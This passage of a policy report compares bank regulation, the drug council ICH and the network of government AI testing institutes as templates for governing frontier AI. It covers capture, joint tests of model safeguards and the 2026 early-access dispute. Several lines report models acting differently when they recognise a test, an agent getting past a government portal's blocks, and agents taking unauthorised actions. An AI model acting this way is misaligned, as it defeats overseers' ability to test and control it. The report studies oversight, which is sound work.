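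The two studies answer somewhat different questions. Lall selected provisions on which the Committee had failed to meet its own aims, and in each of them the lobby got what it wanted. This selection helps explain how an important decision changed, but it cannot show how often lobbying fails, a question better suited to Young's comparison of campaigns. Banks can lose many arguments and still win the one that matters most to them, and permission to use their own models was worth billions of dollars. Regulators may also have believed in the models, although their own economists had warned them about the weaknesses.

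Young later argued that the 2008 crisis had damaged many of the industry's usual lobbying tools. The American reversal between 2023 and 2026 suggests that they recovered, at least in Washington. In *Bank Lobbying*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Igan and Lambert (2019) found the evidence consistent with regulatory capture. In a lawsuit, the campaign group Better Markets accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to influence the new American rules. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the suit as premature, according to Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*. No court has ruled on the accusation.

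AI developers' own safety tests raise the same problem as banks' own models, because in both cases a company helps to measure the risk that determines how strictly regulators treat it. Young's results suggest that conflicts among developers, such as over whether to publish their models' weights, would weaken their lobbying, but developers have a common interest in relying on their own tests. Small banks joined the consultations on Basel II too late to change much, so a council on AI should consult outsiders before it writes a first draft. Lall expects early access to matter much less where well-informed legislators can reject the result, which is one more reason to involve parliaments.

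### A Basel-style system for frontier AI

The Committee has discussed frontier AI mainly as something that could help banks find weaknesses in their computer systems or help criminals attack them, it reported after its May meeting (Basel Committee, 2026). Others want to apply the Committee's methods to AI developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026), the most detailed proposal, recommends macro-prudential rules for the models that developers use internally, often before anyone outside has access to them. Such rules aim to protect a whole sector from risks that build up in many firms at once.

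The system would have two parts. In the first, developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model is escaping control. A government coordinator would pass each report to a specialist group with a response plan ready. The coordinator could also notice patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating safeguards on two developers' models. Each country would have its own coordinator, and all would use the same reporting format.

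The second part would tie safeguards to three measurements:

- *Effective compute-at-risk* is C × A × R. C is the computing power used to train the model. A and R run from 0 to 1 and rate how independently the model acts and how many users and systems it can affect, compared with the highest level in the sector.
- *Cumulative red-team hours* count the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester lacks independence or has limited access.
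- The *alignment robustness score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of testing by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if the testers can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if they can only send it questions. A higher first score, or lower second and third scores, would trigger stricter controls, such as cutting the model off from networks, slowing its deployment or requiring an independent audit.

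Mehta matches six features of bank regulation with counterparts for AI.

| In banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI | What exists already, according to Mehta |
|---|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and auditing for riskier models | No full equivalent |
| Stricter rules for banks whose failure would endanger the system | Stricter rules for the most important developers | A similar category for models in the EU AI Act |
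| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities advance quickly | Nothing |
| Standard public disclosures | Published computing use, test results and incident counts | Some duties in EU law, and voluntary reports |
| Plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model | Some company commitments, which Anthropic replaced in 2026 |
| Supervisors with technical expertise | Government units with machine-learning expertise | AI institutes and the EU's AI Office |

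The output floor is probably the most useful idea to copy. Mehta would have developers publish their own risk estimate next to one that follows standard rules, so that outsiders could see the difference. The standard rules would set a floor, so a developer could gain little by choosing favourable assumptions. Experience in banking also supports Mehta's claim that countries can use common standards without a global regulator, although the market risk rules suggest they may apply them years apart.

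Banks also improve their figures around reporting dates, a practice called window dressing, and the Basel Committee (2026) adopted final measures against it in October. Mehta would measure AI risk over a period, which makes it harder for a developer to improve its results just for a single date. But unlike loans, some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, and measuring for longer will not solve this if the model recognises the test every time.

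Compute-at-risk also has a weakness, which is that it multiplies its factors, so a powerful model that seems unable to reach outside systems would score close to zero. Mehta would therefore set a minimum value for reach. This seems necessary, since the OpenAI agent reached a system it was not supposed to use when it got past the blocks on an Australian government portal.

Differences in legal authority are harder to address through a council's design. Bank supervisors could inspect banks and order them to raise capital long before they agreed on a common standard. Mehta would put two American agencies in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but neither can require developers to report incidents. Mehta therefore proposes a voluntary pilot that lawmakers could later make compulsory. In the EU, the AI Office already has legal powers, but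 much purely internal use of AI falls outside the AI Act.

Supervisors also had data. The latest exercise, reported in the Basel Committee's *Basel III liquidity indicators increase slightly* (2026), covered 150 banks, and the Committee has published such results since 2012. Mehta notes that banking needed decades of regular reporting before supervisors could measure how closely large banks depended on one another. AI has no such record, and no balance sheet for an auditor to check. Investors continually reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for the risk that a developer's models pose. A central bank can lend money to stop a panic when precautions fail, but nobody could do the equivalent for an AI system that had spread out of control.

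Mehta acknowledges most of these differences, and the danger that ratios and risk categories might look rigorous without measuring much. Mehta therefore proposes testing and correcting the first scores in exercises. That is sensible for a pilot, but governments should not relax other precautions because of a good score until the exercises have shown that the scores have predictive value.

Basel I spread partly because foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London. Governments could similarly keep an untested AI model off their markets, but a developer that uses a model only for its own research does not need to sell it abroad. To oversee the internal systems that Mehta wants to cover, a council would depend almost entirely on the government of the country where the developer works.

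## The international council of drug regulators and drug companies

Drug companies have seats on the council that writes the rules for testing their products, whereas banks had to lobby the Basel Committee from outside. Regulators and research-based drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan founded the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) in April 1990. At the time, each country set its own requirements, so a company that wanted to sell a new drug in all three markets might have to repeat studies. By 2021 the council had produced 67 guidelines, including ones on manufacturing, toxicity tests and clinical trials, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021).

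### Who belongs and who pays

Three regulators and three industry associations founded the council. Companies take part only through associations, such as PhRMA for large American drug makers. In June 2026 the council had 25 members and 43 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Hong Kong became the 20th regulatory member in November, as *HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026) reports, and industry associations hold the other six seats. The regulators of the United States, China and Taiwan are all members, so political rivals can share a council when the subject is technical and they all want the result.

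A regulator must apply three basic guidelines before joining, and must then plan to apply five more within five years. Hong Kong qualified in three years, although its government had expected to need eight to ten. An AI council could likewise admit only governments that already require some testing at home. That condition might exclude a government whose membership the council needs because leading developers are on its territory.

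Pink Sheet's *ICH seeks independence from innovator industry funds, more members and legal status* reported that companies that develop new drugs used to be the main source of the council's money. Members now pay fees. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the 2017 budget was about $1.7 million, and fees ranged from about $20,000 to $238,000 for each founding member. The three founding industry associations therefore supplied about 42% of the budget. Members also pay for their own experts to attend. The secretariat had five staff, according to the Graduate Institute (2019), so the council depends on those experts for nearly all of its technical work.

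### How a proposal becomes a guideline

Any member or observer can propose a topic. The Management Committee, which has room for nine regulators and five industry associations, decides which proposals to recommend to the Assembly, which includes every member. If the Assembly agrees, experts write a short concept paper and then start drafting the guideline. The companies' role varies by step.

| Step | What happens | What companies do | Who decides |
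|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | The Assembly considers the recommended proposals | Propose topics and help to select them | All members by consensus, or regulators alone if it comes to a vote |
| 1 | A working group writes a technical document | Write it together with regulators | The group's lead experts |
| 2a | Members consider the document | Join in the consensus | All members |
| 2b | The document becomes a draft guideline | Nothing | Regulators |
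| 3 | Regulators consult the public, and the group revises the draft | Send comments and help with revisions | The working group prepares the final text |
| 4 | The Assembly adopts the guideline | Nothing | Regulators |
| 5 | Each country puts it into effect | Support compliance | Each regulator under its own law |

Companies can delay a guideline, but they can't veto it, because only regulators vote if the Assembly fails to reach consensus. As of 2021, the members had never needed a vote to choose a topic. This may be because regulators and companies wanted the same things, or because regulators avoided topics that companies would resist.

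Companies' influence is greatest in the working groups. In May 2021 there were 34 groups with 759 experts. The European industry association, EFPIA, has more than 60 experts in these groups and has supplied two of the rapporteurs, who lead the scientific discussion. Each group now also has a regulatory chair, who keeps it to the agreed procedure and timetable.

An adopted guideline is hard to change. The American drug regulator, the FDA, tells its staff that any substantive change after sign-off needs the approval of all parties. This creates some risk of the joint-decision trap, although regulators keep their own legal powers.

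### The reform of 2015

The members changed the balance between regulators and companies in stages. In 2012 the steering committee agreed to give regulators the final say over guidelines, because they are responsible for public health. The following year the council began to publish agendas and work plans, and released an 82-page account of its procedures, as RAPS reported. In October 2015 the members turned the informal conference into an association under Swiss law.

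*ICH Reform* (Lindström-Gommers, 2016), written by the chair of the new Assembly, lists five aims. The members wanted to separate the regulators' decisions more clearly from the industry's role, make the process more open, admit more countries and industries, give the council a legal form, and rely less on industry money. Some of this was a response to growth, since an informal arrangement among six parties would not have suited a much larger membership. But the changes to voting and funding also addressed an obvious weakness, since the industry had been the main funder of a body that set its safety rules.

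The reform left company experts in the working groups but brought in associations whose interests differ from the founders'. These include associations of generic drug makers, which compete with the companies that hold the patents.

### What capture means and how to show it

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in 1971. An industry can gain a great deal from the state's power to compel people, through subsidies, fixed prices, or rules that keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes. In return, it can offer politicians votes and money. A few companies with much to gain organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Stigler therefore concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit."

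Stigler inferred what a regulation was for from who had gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They also show that a famous letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, is weak evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the railway regulator, because it would increasingly come to see things as the railways did. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

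Carpenter and Moss use a definition of capture that requires intent and action by the industry. They therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, and to show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They accept that this test will miss some real cases, since intent is hard to prove, but they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. They also distinguish weak capture, where the industry makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than without it, from strong capture, where the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely.

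Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that protect established companies from competition. With medicines and AI, people more often fear that companies will weaken the rules, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" capture. Both can happen at once, because a large company may want tests that it can easily afford but a small rival can't.

### Pressure and dependence

An industry can influence a regulator by pressuring it or by knowing more than it does. Pressure includes lobbying, funding, job offers and complaints to ministers. In the 1980s, for example, British drug companies pressed their government for faster approvals, and Margaret Thatcher's ministers, who already wanted less state intervention, were sympathetic. Regulators depend on a company when they can judge its product only from information it supplies. The company can then influence them without lobbying or lying, by choosing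 which questions to study and which results to emphasise.

Pressure from companies and dependence on them need different remedies. Governments can reduce the pressure by paying for the council themselves and keeping companies out of the vote, and the ICH reform went some way towards both. But even when only regulators vote, they still depend on companies if they do not understand the text, so they need their own scientists and a legal right to the underlying data.

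Dependence also makes capture harder to prove. Suppose regulators relax a test because all the available studies, which companies paid for, suggest that it is useless. The companies benefit, but an investigator would have to show that they slanted the evidence to get that result. If they did not slant it, the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, even if the decision later proves wrong.

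### Did common rules lower safety standards?

In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), the sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed studied the toxicity tests that ICH members agreed on during the 1990s. The members halved the longest routine toxicity studies in rodents, from 12 months to six. For other animals they settled on nine months, between the 12 that American regulators had expected and the six that European regulators accepted. Abraham and Reed concluded that regulators and large companies had loosened the standards and justified this with promises of innovation and scientific progress. They found it highly implausible that weaker tests would bring patients better treatment.

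Companies had normally tested whether a new drug causes cancer by giving it to both rats and mice for two years. These studies took at least three years to plan, carry out and interpret, and used more than 1,200 animals. A 1997 guideline allowed companies to replace one of the two with a shorter test, for instance in genetically modified mice. Abraham and Ballinger (2011), in *Power, expertise and the limits of representative democracy*, argued that regulators had adopted the industry's goal of faster development and presented it as progress in genetics, with little evidence that the public was as well protected as before.

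The council's defenders reply that many of the old tests were duplicates. The American National Academies have pointed out that conflicting national rules can force companies to run additional animal studies and trials, which expose more patients to experimental drugs. Toxicologists had also come to regard the two-year studies as unreliable guides to cancer in people. But this does not show that the replacements were better, since scientists still knew little about how well they predicted human cancer when the council first recommended them.

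To identify the public interest in the test from Carpenter and Moss, Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking to the laws that a legislature has passed, and drug laws tell regulators to protect public health. Policy clearly moved towards what companies wanted, but it moved away from public health only if the dropped tests would have revealed dangers that the remaining ones miss. The defence is therefore stronger for removing duplicate tests than for shortening tests. Removing a second copy of the same study loses little, but a study cut from 12 months to six could miss harm that appears in the ninth month.

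The industry's part in the change is also hard to isolate. Company experts helped write the guidelines and their associations helped pay for the council, but regulators had their own reasons to want fewer animal tests and shorter reviews. Abraham and Reed make a good case that the industry had influence and that the council described lower requirements too favourably. Weak capture is possible, but strong capture is not plausible because patients would be in far more danger if nobody required companies to test their drugs.

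### Ten years to drop a rat study

A later change to the cancer guideline shows how regulators can deal with their dependence on companies. In May 2012 the council started work on rules for omitting the two-year rat study when it would add nothing useful. The stated aim was to do so "without compromising safety" (Gaffney, 2012, *ICH Looking to Establish New Harmonized Guideline on Carcinogenicity Testing*). Companies stood to save time and money. *Rodent Carcinogenicity Testing* (Brennan, 2016) reported that the European regulator also wanted to use fewer animals.

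The proposal rested on the hypothesis that scientists could often predict a drug's cancer risk from evidence they already had. The regulators decided to test this before changing the guideline. In a public notice, ICH encouraged companies to write an assessment of each drug, predicting its cancer risk and saying whether the rat study would be worthwhile. Regulators could then compare the predictions with the study results. According to RAPS, the working group was still collecting these confidential assessments in late 2016.

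A draft appeared in May 2021, according to Eglovitch (2021), in *To speed drug development, ICH proposes reducing rat carcinogenicity testing*, and regulators adopted the final text in August 2022. Under the new guideline, S1B(R1), ICH asks companies to consider six kinds of evidence:

- how the drug's intended target in the body works;
- what else the drug acts on;
- tissue changes in earlier long-term animal studies;
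- effects on hormones;
- damage to genes;
- effects on the immune system.

The company then draws one of three conclusions. If the drug is likely to cause cancer in people, the rat study is unnecessary because the label will have to carry a warning anyway. If it is unlikely to, the company can ask regulators to let it skip the study. If the evidence leaves real doubt, the company does the study as before. A drug that passes this assessment usually still needs a cancer study in mice.

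The case that companies captured the regulators is weaker here than for the changes of the 1990s. Companies again got a cheaper procedure, and *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (van der Laan, 2023) gives the cost of the old studies as one reason for the revision, alongside the number of animals. But the regulators treated the companies' claim as something to test, and they kept the power to refuse a waiver. Outsiders still had to trust the regulators' reading of confidential documents. The process took ten years, even though both sides wanted the change.

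### What frontier AI lacks

Drug regulators have a strong position in the council because a company cannot sell a new medicine without their approval. If they fail to agree, each keeps its own requirements, and companies have to meet all of them. Companies therefore want a common standard and have reason to accept a fairly strict one. An AI developer, however, can release a model without prior approval in most places, even the European Union. Regulators in a similar council for AI would therefore lack the legal power that makes drug companies cooperate.

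Drug regulators also learn from the approval process, because every company that wants to sell a drug must submit its studies. Over the years, an agency sees the successes and failures of many competitors. Without a similar duty on AI developers, a government may get only as much access to a model as its developer allows. Developers also employ most of the people who understand how the models work. A workshop speaker cited in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013) credited ICH's success partly to its small number of members with comparable technical ability. Governments differ much more in their ability to assess frontier models.

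The drug industry is also less concentrated than frontier AI. Its associations represent many companies, and the makers of generic drugs can contradict the makers of new ones. An association of the leading AI developers would have a handful of members, who would share an interest in cheap tests. An AI council could give separate seats to companies that use the models or defend computer systems against them, because they suffer some of the harm when a model is unsafe.

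Several of ICH's rules would still be worth adopting. Governments could invite developers' experts to help write a test but exclude them from the vote to adopt it, publish the experts' names, and have a regulator chair every working group. Governments should pay for the secretariat themselves, which would be easy with a budget this size. Paying for enough government scientists to challenge a draft in the working group, before the companies' version becomes the starting point, would be harder.

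An AI council that wants a common vocabulary for incidents could learn from MedDRA, the drug council's dictionary of medical terms, which gives a side effect the same name in every report. More than 6,000 organisations in over 125 countries were using it by about 2017. Drug companies and regulators both benefit from it, and AI developers would probably benefit from a similar one.

The rat study suggests a way to handle a developer's request to drop an expensive safety test. The developer would first use only the cheaper evidence to predict in writing what the full test will find. A government institute would then run or supervise the full test, and the council would allow the shortcut only after many such predictions had proved right. Because AI models change within months, while rats changed little between 2012 and 2022, any permission would need an early expiry date, and developers would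 have to make new predictions for each new kind of model.

ICH also gave companies seats long before it let patient organisations take part. Its founding regulators thought the World Health Organization could best represent patients, and made it an observer. By 2021 international patient organisations could also apply to become observers, but one former official who supported the idea was still hoping they would join, and another contributor to the anniversary publication considered the guidelines too technical for them. Many AI tests would be just as technical for members of the public, but independent researchers would understand them. If the council gave these researchers seats and paid for their time, they could question a developer's evidence in a working group.

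## The international network of government AI testing institutes

Unlike drug regulators, government AI institutes usually see an unreleased product only if its developer chooses to show it to them. Nine countries and the European Union have formed a network through which their institutes test models together and compare methods. In 2026 the White House asked two American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, which coordinates the network.

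### From safety to measurement

The network grew out of a statement that governments signed at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, was its first chair. According to NIST's launch fact sheet (2024), the members agreed to work on safety research, good testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing.

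The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The founding mission statement discussed understanding safety risks and how to reduce them, while the 2025 announcement discussed measuring what advanced AI can do and the public trust that helps businesses adopt it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

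The change narrowed the network's purpose, as Buchanan and Tullock would recommend for a group whose members disagree sharply. It may also have made staying easier for the Trump administration, although that reason does not appear in the announcement. All ten members were still in the network when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

The network cannot require a developer to provide a model, and its guidance is not binding. Shortly before the first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it was better described as a gathering than as an organisation. Deadlock is hardly possible because a member can stay out of a project without stopping it. For example, the third joint test went ahead without the United States.

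### Three joint tests

By November 2026 the network had published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reports that a search found no later ones.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |
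| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two models, with two others as judges |
| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
| What the models had to do | Answer general questions, keep to the facts in a given text, work in several languages | Refuse to help with crimes, privacy breaches and copyright violations, and resist attempts to bypass their safeguards | Carry out tasks with tools without leaking data or assisting fraud; cybersecurity tasks |

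The pilot showed that small differences in method, or in how engineers had optimised a model, could change the results, though NIST did not say by how much.

In the language test described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them all on its own platform. Another AI model and people at the institutes who knew the language then judged the answers. On average, the human judges found 85.1% of one tested model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against deliberate attempts to bypass them, where at least one of the tested models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

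The AI judge and the human judges disagreed about 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In a typical disagreement, the model had given a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a model was asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. It explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a professional. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human judge thought it encouraged the test.

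People can also disagree for legal reasons. The Canadian institute pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test under Canadian law, because the copyright expired there in 2016. In a country where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, the same answer could still count as a failure. A council that wants its members to accept one another's results would have to agree on such points before testing.

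The exercise provides less evidence of how much results differ between institutes. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with a slightly different technical set-up, but most languages had only one run and few human judges.

Models did much worse when they had to act instead of just answering. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the highest pass rate in any language in the agent test was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The rate reached 60% to 70% for a few combinations of model and risk, compared with about 99% at best in the earlier exercise. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison only roughly indicates how much harder it is to make agents safe.

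The network acted on some of what it had learned. Vij and colleagues had recommended trying several AI judges, and the agent test used two. They had also recommended blind testing, but according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the human judges could see the AI judges' verdicts. This could have led the human judges to agree with the AI judges more often, which would make the AI judges look more reliable than they were.

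In July 2026, 20 months after the launch, the members completed their first joint guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and log what they did. The section on comparability addresses the problem found in the pilot by covering model settings and scoring rules. Guidance on agents is still to come, although agents caused the incidents that most worried governments in 2026.

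### Who runs the tests

A member can contribute to a joint test without being able to carry one out. Adan and colleagues examined each member's role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran some tests. Kenya and Canada have no documented test runs in any of the exercises.

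For the agent test, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which only one other member outside the leadership did. But a lead institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenya's staff were among those best placed to notice the errors, but they had little control over the tools that made them. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain their limited roles.

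The institutes' budgets differ greatly. The UK institute has about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Canada gave its institute CA$50 million over five years, an average of CA$10 million a year, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of computing power dedicated to its work.

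The institutes' legal powers do not match their capacity. The EU's AI Office can investigate and fine developers but has few evaluators. The UK institute has far more capacity but no legal right to test models. It has nevertheless had good access to them. A minister said in a June 2026 House of Lords debate, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, that it had been one of a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

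The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on agreements with developers. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An institute without legal powers can still have considerable influence if its government is prepared to act on its findings. In June, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a way to bypass their safeguards. CAISI and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, and the company had to make more before the models returned on 1 July, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

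### The early-access dispute of 2026

The American restrictions in June also affected allies. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that Britain had asked for an exemption and that a source had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says an executive order from the same month had already set out the principle that the US government should get a voluntary preview of the most powerful models before any "trusted partner".

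On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missed test in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

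Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official explained that the developers are American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

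This was a request about the order of testing, so it was milder than a ban. But the order matters a great deal for tests before release, because if a developer launches a model as soon as the American review ends, a partner that tests second has no time to find a fault the first tester missed.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the decision (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. He credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release,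 Reversing Trump Policy*).

The network has no rules about access, so nobody had broken one. Britain coordinated the network and had its best-funded institute, yet it regained access through talks with Washington and the companies. A member with less to offer might not have regained it. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of negotiation and still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

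Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called the withheld model "just the start of what is to come", TNW reported. McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The reversal in October is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this forecast, but the motive for withholding models remains.

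If the United States excludes the UK institute's testers, it also loses a second opinion on models that Americans will use. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considers the UK institute to have more overall capacity than CAISI. In August 2026 the UK testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions. Britain therefore has some bargaining power, which most other members lack.

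Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory, since an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Mandatory testing would help with models that developers want to sell in Britain, but it might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a group of American organisations.

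Members could instead agree that whichever institute tests a model first will send the others its main findings before the model's release. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested sharing some results so that institutes without access would still know about the risks. They also foresaw that companies might become less willing to cooperate and that governments would withhold findings relevant to national security. The second problem is the greater obstacle, because Washington's worry in 2026 was models' hacking ability, which is also what its allies most need to know about. At first, the rule would probably have to require only a short warning that a model had reached an agreed level of danger, without describing how the testers got it to do so.

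### A small club or a wider body

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would vote, countries new to the subject would join working groups, and companies, universities and international organisations would contribute to particular projects as observers. They put companies at the lowest level to limit the risk of industry capture. The plan would also have let individual Chinese researchers or university centres take part if the United States and its allies did not want the Chinese government as a full member.

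That compromise still seems sensible for work on methods. The network publishes its guidance, so Chinese testers can follow it without being members, much as countries outside the Basel Committee apply its banking standards. But Adan, Guest and Araujo expected governments to share confidential findings only with existing intelligence partners. Even Britain, one of Washington's closest intelligence partners, had to wait, so China is very unlikely to receive them.

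The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, from July 2026, recommends spreading the network out through regional groups that develop tests suited to their own languages and conditions and share incident categories and methods with everyone else. The joint tests support the case for testing in local languages. But Adan and colleagues' findings suggest that new members would mostly translate prompts and label answers unless they also got direct access to the models and part of the exercise to lead.

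The network also has to decide who should do its daily work. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares three kinds of secretariat. One that rotates among members prevents any country from dominating but loses experience at every handover. A permanent one in a single country is more stable, but other countries may suspect it of bias. One hosted by an organisation such as the UN or the OECD could have more legitimacy, but it risks slower decisions and less cooperation from developers.

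The members moved the lead from the United States to Britain after about a year. Adan, Guest and Araujo had wanted both countries to hold permanent seats in a secretariat, alongside one to three rotating members. Their plan would give continuity, but it would also place the work with the government that controls access to models and the one that had just lost that access. A small secretariat at the OECD could organise tests and keep records at least as well, but it could not get anyone access to a model.

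Germany has no seat of its own and takes part through the EU. It signed the Seoul statement and was a potential member, as was Italy, but the United States announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the final place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). France is a member in its own right as well as through the EU, so a German institute could in principle also seek membership.

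Germany would gain more from such an institute's testing than from the seat. The 2025 test covered ten languages, but not German. A national institute could run tests in German and examine systems that federal and state authorities want to buy. It would add little to Germany's access to frontier models, because the AI Office already has legal powers that no German body could match. It would also compete for staff with the AI Office and the Federal Network Agency, and the Bundesrat already complains that specialists are scarce. Adan, Guest and Araujo warn that an institute in every country could waste resources, and suggest regional ones instead. For Germany, the cheapest useful version would be a small team that works closely with the AI Office and can run its own tests.

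### From network to inspectorate

The most ambitious plan would turn the network into the beginnings of an inspecting agency like the IAEA. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes five phases:

1. The institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. They set up secure ways to share data, test together and divide up specialist work.
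3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on risk thresholds and on the precautions that each requires.
4. A new agency checks whether companies and countries comply, at first by comparing documents and later by monitoring chips remotely.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

An inspector might monitor chips remotely by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen ones. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported training run. The inspector would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

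Belfield argues that AI can be inspected even though software is intangible, because training requires data centres, chips and electricity. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods in nuclear trade has between six and 59 manufacturers. The IAEA also started small, with safeguards only for research reactors and small power reactors, and now has 178 member states. The argument depends on frontier training staying large and concentrated, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

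Two years later, the institutes have done most of what Belfield wanted in the first phase and part of what the second requires. They have tested leading models before release, and have joint exercises and common guidance. They lack a dependable way to share confidential results, and the dispute over Mythos 5.1 concerned something more basic. Belfield also expected the institutes' methods to become standards once governments wrote them into domestic rules. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the American executive order that was supposed to provide some of those rules.

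To get countries to join, Belfield would allow exports of advanced chips only to those whose regulation the agency had certified. This would make agreement easier, since a government that refused would lose access to the chips. It would put pressure on Britain, Japan or Kenya, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It would also give China another reason to build its own. The agency would therefore need American support from the start.

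Part of the fourth phase could begin without any of this. Belfield notes that the easiest check is whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, and whether the institutes' findings match those policies. The network could do that now for every leading developer, using public documents and any results its members are free to share.

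## United Nations bodies, the leaders' call of September 2026 and China's organisation

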